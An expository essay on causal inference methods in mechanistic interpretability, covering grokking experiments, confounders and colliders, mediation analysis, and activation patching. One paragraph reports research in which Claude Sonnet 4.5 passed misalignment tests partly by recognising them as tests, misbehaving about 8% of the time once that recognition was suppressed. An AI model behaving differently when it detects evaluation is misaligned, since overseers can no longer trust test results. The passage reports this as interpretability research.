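# Causal inference methods for mechanistic explanations of deep learning

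## What a causal explanation of a neural network must show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A causal explanation of a network identifies something in the network or its training that makes it behave as it does, and rests on evidence about what would have happened if that thing had been different. Causal inference is a set of methods for reaching such conclusions and stating the assumptions behind them. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists developed many of these methods to study patients and populations. Deep learning researchers have adopted them because much of what they know about networks is only correlational.

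Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same once training has ended. A training run is the complete process that produces the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. Before the run, the experimenter chooses the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) and the weight decay (how strongly each step also shrinks the weights towards zero). A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point during the run.

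Much of the causal work on training concerns grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen examples long after fitting its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described it in networks of about 400,000 weights that learned tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed value as hours do on a clock. In one run on division modulo 97, with half of the table as training examples, the network answered those examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples that networks needed, compared with most other changes tried. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reported weaker grokking on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, in a slightly unusual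 set-up, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression. The runs take little compute to repeat, and many internal quantities can change during the long delay before the network generalises, so there are many candidate causes.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Researchers need causal inference to explain a neural network even though they can read every number in it. In a tutorial on explanation methods, the Stanford AI Lab points out that following a network's arithmetic line by line does not show whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks through their internal causes. They note that researchers in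 this field can repeat experiments perfectly and alter any part of a network, but understanding still lags behind.

People want a higher-level description of a network, and any such description is a hypothesis that needs testing. The Stanford tutorial gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that a group of its units holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5 that group should hold 4, and on 4, 5, 6 it should hold 9. If a researcher copies the group's state from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, the output should change from 9 to 14, the sum of 9 and 5. An output of 14 is evidence that the network uses those units as hypothesized.

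The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to refusal, where a chat model declines to carry out a request. Questions at the lowest level, association, are about whether two things occur together. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and *y* be whether the model refuses. If p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*), the activations help predict refusal. This doesn't show that they cause it, because an earlier layer may represent some other property of the prompt that affects both the activations and the refusal.

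An intervention changes one of the two to see what happens. In the intervention written do(*h* := *h*′), a researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values *h*′ and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If p(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) differs from the usual rate of refusal, the change affects refusal on the tested prompts. Other layers may serve the same function, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompt.

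A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful prompt would have refused it if its activations had been *h*′. In medicine nobody can see the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can run a network twice on one prompt and change one thing. Researchers can do the same with training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes an experiment that continued four copies of a half-trained network from one saved state. In two of the copies, the experimenters held the weights at different overall sizes and kept everything else the same. The copy with the larger weights took more than three times as long to generalise. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard counterfactual claims as the hardest to support. A rerun shows the effect of the researcher's exact edit, but whether a component was *necessary* for an output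 also depends on what the rest of the network does without it.

Interpretability papers often use evidence from one level to support claims at another. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. This figure depends on how they interpreted verbs. For instance, they counted "encodes" as a word that can express a counterfactual claim, but many authors may mean something weaker by it.

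### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. For example, a graph for grokking experiments might include the strength of weight decay, the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights, a measure of their overall size), and the time until the network generalises. Suppose that, across runs with different weight decay, networks with a smaller norm generalise earlier. In one possible graph, weight decay has arrows to both the norm and the time, with no arrow between those two. Weight decay is then a confounder, and shrinking the norm by other means would not change when the network generalises. Another possible graph is a chain, weight decay → norm → time, in which the norm is a mediator and shrinking it would make the network generalise earlier.

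The correlation between weight norm and time to generalise is the same in both cases. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, distinguished the two cases by holding the norm at chosen values throughout training. Networks with a higher norm generalised later, so the norm affects the time to generalise, at least in the small networks they used. Weight decay may also act by other routes. Mediation analysis divides its total effect into an indirect part, which passes through the norm, and a direct part, which does not.

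A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect, and selecting cases by its value can bias a comparison. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained networks for up to 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with and without projection, which rescales a network's internal vectors to length one. In one matched pair of conditions, all ten runs with projection exceeded 95% accuracy on unseen examples, after 4,500 epochs on average. Only two of the ten runs without projection did so, after 44,100 epochs on average. Success within the limit is a collider because it depends on both projection and the random seed. Comparing only successful runs means comparing all ten seeds with projection to the two fastest seeds without it. The ratio of the averages, 9.8, is too small because the eight excluded runs would have needed more than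 50,000 epochs, if they generalised at all. Hampton and colleagues do not interpret such ratios as overall causal effects, and they also report an average over all runs.

The graph determines which variables an analyst should hold fixed. Comparing runs with equal values of a confounder removes a spurious association. Doing the same with a mediator hides part of a real effect, and doing it with a collider can create an association where none existed.

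### What random assignment does

Confounding requires an arrow into the proposed cause. If a coin toss decides which training runs get a high learning rate, nothing about the runs can influence the choice, which removes every such arrow, including those from variables nobody thought of. The two groups of runs then differ only in the learning rate, its effects and chance, and the differences due to chance shrink as the number of runs grows. Companies don't assign settings at random when they train models for use. If a developer gives its largest models both the newest data and the lowest learning rate, an outsider cannot tell whether size, data or learning rate made them behave differently.

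In training runs, researchers can also improve on random assignment by using the same seed under every setting. Truong and colleagues did this, so each run with a controlled norm had the same initial weights and training examples as its uncontrolled counterpart. Hampton and colleagues crossed four two-valued settings to get 16 combinations and trained each with the same ten seeds, so no combination could get better results just because it had better starting points.

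Random assignment supports causal claims only about the variable that researchers assigned. In a separate comparison, Hampton and colleagues measured how many directions the network's representations of its input symbols effectively occupied after 50,000 epochs, and found about 80 in the fast-generalising configuration and about 23 in the baseline. They had assigned the configuration but only observed the number of directions, so they did not attribute the faster generalisation to that number. Even an assigned variable can combine several changes. Projection changed both the geometry of the internal vectors and the size of the numbers entering the final layer, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

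### From a question to a number

An estimand is the quantity that a study aims to measure. If a network with seed *s* needs T₁(s) epochs to generalise with projection and T₀(s) without it, one estimand is the average of T₁(s) − T₀(s) over all seeds. Identification is the argument that enough data would determine this quantity. The experimenter can run each seed both ways with nothing else changed, but the runs stop at 50,000 epochs. If a run without projection has not generalised by then, the data give only a lower bound on T₀(s), so they do not determine the average. Researchers can add an assumption about the unfinished runs, or choose an estimand that the data do determine, such as the average difference with both times capped at 50,000 epochs.

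The last step is estimation, which means calculating a value and its uncertainty from ten seeds, with accuracy checked every 200 epochs. More seeds make the estimate more precise, but they cannot make an unidentified quantity identifiable.

An estimator also needs a comparison with a case where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found regions that appeared to predict social emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

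### Two meanings of "why"

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) distinguishes asking why a finished model gives a certain output on a certain input from asking why training produced a model that behaves this way. The two questions need different units of evidence. A finished model's weights are fixed and each input is a case, so ten thousand prompts supply ten thousand cases. For a question about training, each run is a case, so ten thousand prompts to one model still count as one.

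Biderman and colleagues argue that their field has neglected the role of training. Most studies of circuits, the sets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour, examine one model and often one checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, they usually do not know whether training with another random seed would produce the same circuit. Biderman and colleagues also describe a case in which the history of training changed how a finding was understood. Researchers once thought that neurons responding only to particular classes of output were promising units of explanation. Later work found that these neurons harm performance, and still later work found that they are left over from early training.

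Even questions about training need a precise estimand. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this with data attribution, which seeks the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so the answer depends on whether one imagines reshuffling the data and training again, or keeps the order of the actual run and asks how much each example influenced that particular model. Researchers commonly confuse these two questions.

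Many engineers would reply that large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough as long as systems keep improving. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) defends a related position for interpretability at Google DeepMind. It argues that researchers should pick measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and accept very incomplete understanding. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in an existing set of tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers did not need to know how training had produced the recognition.

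Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering works, but they object that nobody can foresee failures without a theory of training, and that success with one size of model gives limited guidance for the next. The disagreement is about how far a good test result carries over to situations outside the test. The pragmatists' record on this is mixed. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

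Practical work has moved some way towards the question about training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has turned from explaining networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. The needs he lists include finding the root causes of misbehaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods, described how the company Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Developers can repair a model without knowing where a fault came from, but to prevent the fault in the next model they need some claim about what training does.

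The kinds of evidence available for either question differ most in what somebody assigned and what researchers could only observe.

| Evidence | What is assigned | What is only observed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation inside a trained network | Nothing beyond the choice of inputs | Activations and outputs | Finished model |
| Intervention inside a trained network | The value of an activation | The output | Finished model |
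| Experiment that controls the proposed cause during training, as in Truong and colleagues | The proposed cause, such as the weight norm | Whether and when the behaviour appears | Training |
| Planned sweep of settings, as in Hampton and colleagues | Hyperparameters and seeds | Internal quantities and the behaviour | Training |
| Natural experiment within one run | The treatment, by circumstances that resemble chance | The behaviour that follows | Training |
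| Released models and one-off runs | Nothing at random | Settings, internal quantities and behaviour | Training |

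## How mediation analysis divides an effect

Researchers need exact definitions and strong assumptions to divide the effect of weight decay into a part that passes through the weight norm and a part that does not. Statisticians developed mediation analysis for studies of patients and survey respondents, and they need most of its assumptions because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Even with perfect data, the parts of an effect, as researchers usually define them, do not always add up to the total effect.

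### Four effects

Let X be a treatment, equal to 1 if a unit receives it and 0 if not. A unit may be a patient, a training run or an input to a trained network. Let M be the mediator and Y the outcome. M(x) is the value the mediator would take under treatment x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome that would follow from setting the treatment to x and the mediator to m. If nobody interferes with the mediator, the outcome under treatment x is Y(x, M(x)). Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes because each unit has all of them but we normally observe only those for the treatment it received.

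| Effect | Definition for one unit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The treatment, and the mediator with it |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | The treatment, while the researcher holds the mediator at m |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The treatment, while the mediator keeps its untreated value |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Only the mediator, which moves to its treated value |

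Averaging over units gives the effects for a population. Robins and Greenland (1992) defined the natural direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* and called it "pure". Pearl (2001) gave it its present name in *Direct and Indirect Effects* and paired it with the indirect effect in the last row.

Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Treated patients take more aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A doctor who plans to give every patient the same dose of aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. The manufacturer may want to know whether the drug would still work in a version that caused no headaches. Each patient would then take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because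 holding other variables constant cannot block the direct path.

### When the parts do not add up

Suppose that two components of a system, M₁ and M₂, each copy a binary input X, and we want to know how much of the effect of X on the output passes through M₁. "Direct" here means only "not through M₁", so any effect that passes through M₂ counts as direct.

Suppose the output is Y = M₁ OR M₂. Changing X from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X goes from 0 to 1 but M₁ stays at 0. M₂ becomes 1, so Y becomes 1 and the direct effect is 1. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays at 0 but M₁ goes from 0 to 1. Y again becomes 1, so the indirect effect is also 1, and the two effects add up to 2.

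Now let Y = M₁ AND M₂, so Y is 1 only if both components are 1. The total effect is still 1. If X is 1 but M₁ is kept at 0, Y stays at 0. If X is 0 and M₁ is set to 1, Y also stays at 0 because M₂ is 0. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both 0, even though Y cannot be 1 without M₁. Pearl describes a similar case in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

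A different equation does hold in every case. Start from the total effect, then add and subtract Y(1, M(0)):

TE = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1))]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second describes a treated unit whose mediator alone goes back to its untreated value, which is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from X = 1 to X = 0. Therefore

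TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0).

Returning M₁ to 0 while X stays at 1 leaves the OR system's output at 1, because M₂ is still 1, but lowers the AND system's output from 1 to 0.

| System | TE(0→1) | NDE(0→1) | NIE(0→1) | NIE(1→0) | The identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = M₁ OR M₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 = 1 − 0 |
| Y = M₁ AND M₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 = 0 − (−1) |

In a linear system, the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect, so the identity becomes a sum of a direct and an indirect part. Many authors get a sum in all cases by defining the indirect effect as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the second bracket with its sign reversed. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) follows this convention. This definition assigns M₁ none of the effect in the OR system and all of it in the AND system, even though M₁ and M₂ are interchangeable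 in both. A claim that some percentage of an effect "goes through" a component therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### The regression method

Before these definitions became common, most social scientists used a method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out its three regressions:

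Y = α₁ + β₁X + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂X + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃X + γM + ε₃

Here β₂ is the change in the mediator associated with treatment, and γ is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in the mediator, with treatment held fixed. Baron and Kenny advised researchers to check that β₁, β₂ and γ all differ from zero, then interpret the product β₂γ as the mediated effect.

The check on β₁ is unnecessary and can mislead. Substituting the second equation into the third gives β₁ = β₃ + β₂γ, so β₁ can be zero when a direct and an indirect effect cancel. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis, so its direct and indirect effects oppose each other.

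Imai and colleagues prove that β₂γ equals the average indirect effect if the relations are linear, the indirect effect is the same with and without treatment, and the data satisfy a causal assumption called sequential ignorability, described below. Adding a term κXM to the third regression relaxes the second requirement by letting the mediator's effect depend on treatment. The indirect effect is then β₂γ for untreated units and β₂(γ + κ) for treated ones.

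With this extra term, the total effect exceeds the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects by κβ₂. The OR system can be written as Y = X + M₁ − XM₁, because M₂ always equals X. So κ is −1, β₂ is 1, and the total falls short of the sum by 1. The AND system is Y = XM₁, so κ is 1 and the total exceeds the sum by 1. Finding κ in these systems requires intervening to set M₁ separately from X. Regression on ordinary observations can't find it, because M₁ always equals X, so the data never include a case in which X is 1 and M₁ is 0.

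### Sequential ignorability

When researchers cannot set the mediator, they need assumptions that let them compare different units. Let C stand for characteristics measured before treatment. The version of sequential ignorability that Imai and colleagues use has two independence conditions and a condition about the range of the data:

1. {Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C. Among units with the same C, treatment is independent of the potential mediators and outcomes. Assigning the treatment at random guarantees this.
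2. Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C. Among units with the same treatment and the same C, the mediator is as good as random. This has to hold even when x′ and x differ.
3. Every treatment has a positive probability at every value of C, and so does every value of the mediator under each treatment. The OR and AND systems violate this condition.

The notation also rests on the assumptions that the outcome may depend on the mediator's value but not on how the mediator got that value, and that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit.

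Given all this, data on X, M, Y and C determine the natural effects. Within each level of C, the indirect effect is

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | X = 0, M = m] × {P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)}.

The indirect effect is how much the average outcome of untreated units would change if each value of the mediator became as common as it is among treated units, while the average outcome at each value stayed the same.

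The second condition causes most of the problems, because assigning the treatment at random does not help to satisfy it. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 136 students were randomly assigned to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters thought that the newscast changed how much students cared about public order, which in turn changed their tolerance of the Klan. But they could not assign students' attitudes. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever newscast they saw.

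Training runs have the same problem. Researchers can randomly assign strong weight decay to some runs, but the resulting weight norm also depends on the initial weights. If some initial weights lead to both a small norm and early generalisation, the two will be correlated among runs with identical weight decay, even if the norm has no effect on generalisation.

Adding a second experiment does not fill the gap, even if the first assigns the treatment at random to find its effect on the mediator and the second assigns the mediator at random to find its effect on the outcome. Keele, Tingley and colleagues show why in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*, using an invented population of four types in which the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator.

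| Share of population | Effect of treatment on mediator | Effect of mediator on outcome | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 30% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 30% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Both experiments would find a positive average effect, but the average mediated effect is negative. A higher mediator lowers the outcome in every unit whose mediator responds to treatment, and raises it only in units whose mediator does not respond. Averages from two separate experiments cannot reveal this, because the mediated effect depends on how the treatment's effect on the mediator combines with the mediator's effect on the outcome within each unit.

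### Cross-world counterfactuals

The natural direct effect contains the term Y(1, M(0)), the outcome a treated unit would have if its mediator took the value it would have had without treatment. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual because it combines an outcome from a world with treatment and a mediator from a world without it. Suppose the mediator is the dose of aspirin a patient takes. A doctor can give a treated patient any dose, but does not know what dose that patient would have taken if untreated. To observe Y(1, M(0)), the doctor would have to record the dose the patient takes while untreated, undo every effect of that period, and then treat the patient while imposing the recorded dose. Robins and Greenland show that even a crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period with the treatment and one without, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without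 special assumptions if it assigns only the treatment.

Researchers usually assume instead that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), at least among units with the same C. Sequential ignorability implies this cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give an example of how it can fail. They imagine a study of whether knee surgery improves older people's quality of life by letting them walk faster. An unknown genetic marker damages natural knee joints, so in people who have not had surgery it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. In people who have had surgery, the marker does not affect the artificial knee or walking speed, but it worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life. Neither group shows any confounding between walking speed and quality of life, but the marker affects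 both M(0), walking speed without surgery, and Y(1, m), quality of life with surgery and walking speed set to m.

Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this example to see how wrong the standard formula could be. With a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula's error never exceeded 0.04 in the range they thought plausible. An error of that size can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

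Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, show that whether the data determine the natural direct effect depends on the choice of causal model. Pearl's model assumes that the unexplained influences on different variables are independent, and under it the data do determine the effect. Weaker models can agree with Pearl's about every experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome and still leave the effect undetermined, so such experiments could never reveal that someone had wrongly adopted the stronger model. Some critics think that a quantity no experiment can measure has no place in science, but Robins and Richardson do not conclude that the natural direct effect is meaningless. They point out that many experiments on ordinary causal effects are also unethical or infeasible, so the line between testable and untestable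 effects is less sharp than the critics suppose.

### Confounders that the treatment causes

The treatment may change a third variable, L, that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, weight decay might alter an early feature of the network's representations during training, which might influence both the later norm and the later accuracy. Randomizing weight decay cannot prevent this, because weight decay itself causes the change in L.

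If an analyst ignores L, the mediator and the outcome remain confounded. Measuring L is still not enough to identify the natural effects, because the untreated mediator M(0) depends on L(0) and the treated outcome Y(1, m) depends on L(1). Data from treated and untreated units show how L is distributed in each group, but not which value of L(0) goes with which value of L(1) in the same unit, and different pairings can give different natural effects. The problem disappears if every relation is linear with constant effects, because L(1) then differs from L(0) by the same amount in every unit.

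This problem is likely to arise in any system with a sequence of mediators. As Zhou and Wodtke (2025) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, an earlier mediator that affects a later one is also a treatment-caused confounder for the later one. They describe two ways around this. An analyst can treat both mediators as a unit and estimate the effect that passes through either of them, or divide the total effect into a part that passes through neither, a part that passes only through the later mediator, and a part that passes through the earlier one, whether or not it then passes through the later one. Both options require measurements of all the relevant mediators and assume that the treatment causes no other confounders.

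### Easier questions and sensitivity analysis

One way to address these difficulties is to estimate interventional effects, which replace a unit's own M(x) with G(x), a value drawn at random from the mediator values that units with the same C would have under treatment x. The interventional indirect effect is the average of Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)). Researchers don't need to know what any particular unit's mediator would have been under the other treatment, and they can determine the effect from data even when the treatment causes a confounder, as long as they have measured that confounder. Rubinstein, Branson and Kennedy (2023), in *Heterogeneous interventional effects with multiple mediators*, use a version for two mediators whose causal order is unknown, with an additional term for the effect of the mediators' dependence on each other.

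The drawback of interventional direct and indirect effects is a weaker link to mechanism. They need not add up to the total effect, and Miles proves that the indirect effect can differ from zero even when no unit has a mediated effect. His proof uses a population with two kinds of unit. In the first kind, treatment changes the mediator, but the mediator does not affect the outcome. In the second, the mediator affects the outcome, but treatment does not change the mediator. Random draws give units of the second kind mediator values from units of the first, so the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4.

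Before Miles's proof, defenders of these effects had argued that such a complete separation would be extremely unusual. Miles grants that an assumption can rule it out, but shows that the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign when every unit's mediated effect has the same sign. Interventional effects are appropriate for evaluating a policy that would actually change the distribution of a mediator, but they are less suitable as evidence about how a particular system works.

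*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) proposes splitting the treatment itself into parts. For example, if smoking affected blood pressure only through nicotine, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show the effect of the rest of the smoke. A future experiment could then test a claim about mediation, if researchers can find parts of the treatment that act separately.

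A sensitivity analysis leaves the original question unchanged and measures how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the answer. In the regressions above, a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome would make the errors ε₂ and ε₃ correlated. Sequential ignorability implies that this correlation, ρ, is zero. Imai and colleagues recalculate the indirect effect for other values of ρ and report how large ρ must be before the effect disappears. They also express this threshold as the share of the variation in the mediator and the outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain.

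Keele and colleagues applied these methods to an experiment that offered unemployed people job-search workshops. The workshops raised the employment rate by an estimated six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. Less than one point of this passed through participants' confidence in their ability to find a job, the mechanism the workshops' designers had expected. Keele and colleagues warn that their sensitivity analysis covers only confounders that exist before treatment, and that no value of ρ separates safe conclusions from unsafe ones.

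An analyst can be more cautious still by dropping the cross-world assumption and calculating bounds, which give the range of effects compatible with the data. In the simulated case where the true direct effect was −0.055, Andrews and Didelez found bounds of −0.42 and 0.57, so almost all the apparent precision of the standard formula came from the assumption.

### Why a trained network is easier than a training run

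Much of this difficulty disappears in a trained network. Its weights are fixed, so processing one input does not affect how it processes the next. A researcher can run it on input 0 and record M(0), then run it on input 1, overwrite the mediator with the recorded value, and read off Y(1, M(0)). This experiment, which a doctor cannot perform, gives the natural effects for one pair of inputs without comparing different units, so the researcher does not need to assume sequential ignorability. Confounders that the input causes are not a problem either, because any earlier component keeps its value from input 1 while the chosen mediator takes its value from input 0, as the definition requires. Activation patching, a standard tool for studying networks, works this way.

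*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) uses mediation analysis as a common framework for mechanistic interpretability, treating neurons, layers and other parts of a network as mediators between input and output. Its formula for the indirect effect compares a normal run with a run on the same input in which the researcher has set the mediator to another value. That value may be the one the mediator takes on a comparison input, zero, or an average over many inputs. Only the first gives a natural indirect effect. Setting the mediator to zero shows what happens at a value that may not occur on either input.

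Even researchers who can set a mediator's value directly can miss its effect if they test in only one direction. Resetting M₁ when the input is 1 has no effect in the OR system, and neither does switching M₁ on when the input is 0 in the AND system. Testing in both directions reveals that the output depends on M₁ in both systems.

Suppose that X is weight decay in a training run, M is the weight norm at step 2,000, and Y is accuracy on unseen examples at step 10,000. The experimenter can train the same seed with and without weight decay and measure both M(0) and M(1), which medicine can't do for a single patient. It is harder to give the run with weight decay the norm of the run without it, because the experimenter must decide how to change the weights. Multiplying all of them by the same factor would produce the right norm, and so would enlarging a single layer, but the two networks might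 then learn differently. Y(1, m) therefore has no single value until the experimenter chooses a method, which violates the assumption that only the mediator's value matters. Copying every weight from the other run avoids the choice, but it also removes any other effects that weight decay had on the weights by step 2,000.

Weight decay keeps acting after step 2,000 and soon changes the norm again, so the mediator is the norm's whole path through training. At each step, the norm affects the next update, which changes other properties of the weights, and these affect both the later norm and the accuracy. Confounders caused by the treatment therefore arise throughout the run. Miles considers it "extremely unlikely" that data could determine natural indirect effects when the treatment varies over time.

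With a small network, an experimenter could record the path of the norm in one run and impose it step by step on another run with the same seed. This would give a natural direct effect, but only for that way of imposing the norm. Each comparison takes several complete runs and yields one unit. When a developer has trained a large model only once, nobody knows M(0), and outsiders have to compare different models under assumptions like those for patients. Researchers who fit a mediation model to a hyperparameter sweep also compare different models under such assumptions. If the outcome is a time, such as the step at which a network generalises, they need further methods.

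A simpler approach is to hold the norm at a value the experimenter chooses, as Truong and colleagues did. Comparing levels of weight decay at a fixed norm gives a controlled direct effect. Subtracting that from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the portion eliminated, which is the part of the effect that would vanish if the mediator were held at that value. This can differ from the part the mediator transmits. Suppose that Y = XM, and that M is 1 in half of all units whatever the treatment. The total effect is 1/2 and the controlled direct effect at M = 0 is zero, so holding M at 0 eliminates the whole effect, even though treatment never changes M. An engineer who only wants to prevent an effect may still find the portion eliminated more useful than the natural effects. Robins and Greenland showed that the portion eliminated can be estimated from a trial that randomly assigns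 both the treatment and an intervention that blocks the mediator, even when the two interact.

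## Interventions inside a trained network

Before 2020, researchers mostly studied the inside of language models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use that information. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues proposed treating parts of a network as mediators between its input and its output, and measuring their natural direct and indirect effects by experiment. Mueller and colleagues credit this proposal with starting a line of research on locating the components responsible for particular behaviours.

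Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and both add their results to the hidden states. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total. Researchers can choose a head, an MLP, a hidden state or a neuron (a single number in a list of activations) as the mediator.

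### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal value of a network with the corresponding value from a run on another input, and measures the change in output. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a model that must choose a verb to follow "The key". The numbers below are invented.

1. Run the model on the original input, "The key", and measure the output. A suitable metric is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Suppose it equals 0.5.
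2. Run the model on a counterfactual input, "The keys", and save its activations. Suppose the metric is now −0.5, so the total effect of changing the input is −1.0.
3. Run the model on "The key" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from "The keys". Later components compute their own values as usual.
4. Measure the output again. If the metric is 0.3, the component's natural indirect effect is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

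The counterfactual input determines which components the experiment can find. "The key" and "The keys" differ only in number, so a component that responds identically to both has no indirect effect here, even if the model could not produce a verb without it. The metric also matters, because if the researcher measured only the probability of "is", a component that made all verbs less likely would look like one that tracks number.

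### Restoring a value and removing it

Suppose a model completes a prompt correctly but fails on a damaged version of it. A researcher can copy a component's value from the intact run into the damaged run to test whether that value is enough to bring back the correct answer while the prompt is still damaged. Copying the value from the damaged run into the intact run tests whether the model can still answer correctly without the original value.

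The two tests measure the indirect effects of opposite changes in the input, so they can disagree, as they do in the OR and AND systems. Calling a component "important" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher names the test.

Researchers who want to remove a value also have to decide what to put in its place.

| Replacement | What a change in the output suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
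| Zero | The model relies on the component in some way | Zero may be far from any value that the component normally takes |
| Mean over many inputs | The model uses something that varies among those inputs | The average may be a value that no single input produces |
| Resampled: the value from a randomly chosen input | The model uses something that differs between the two inputs | The result depends on the draw, so it takes many draws to get a stable average |
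| Value from a matched counterfactual input | The model uses the particular difference between the two inputs | The test misses components that respond to both inputs alike |
| Original value plus random noise | The model is sensitive to disturbance of the component | The noise has no clear meaning and adds random variation |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.1 for singular nouns and 4.9 for plural ones, and later layers rely on it being close to 5. Setting it to zero could badly disrupt the model, even though the activation differs only slightly between singular and plural nouns. Setting it to its mean, 5.0, would remove that difference and change almost nothing else.

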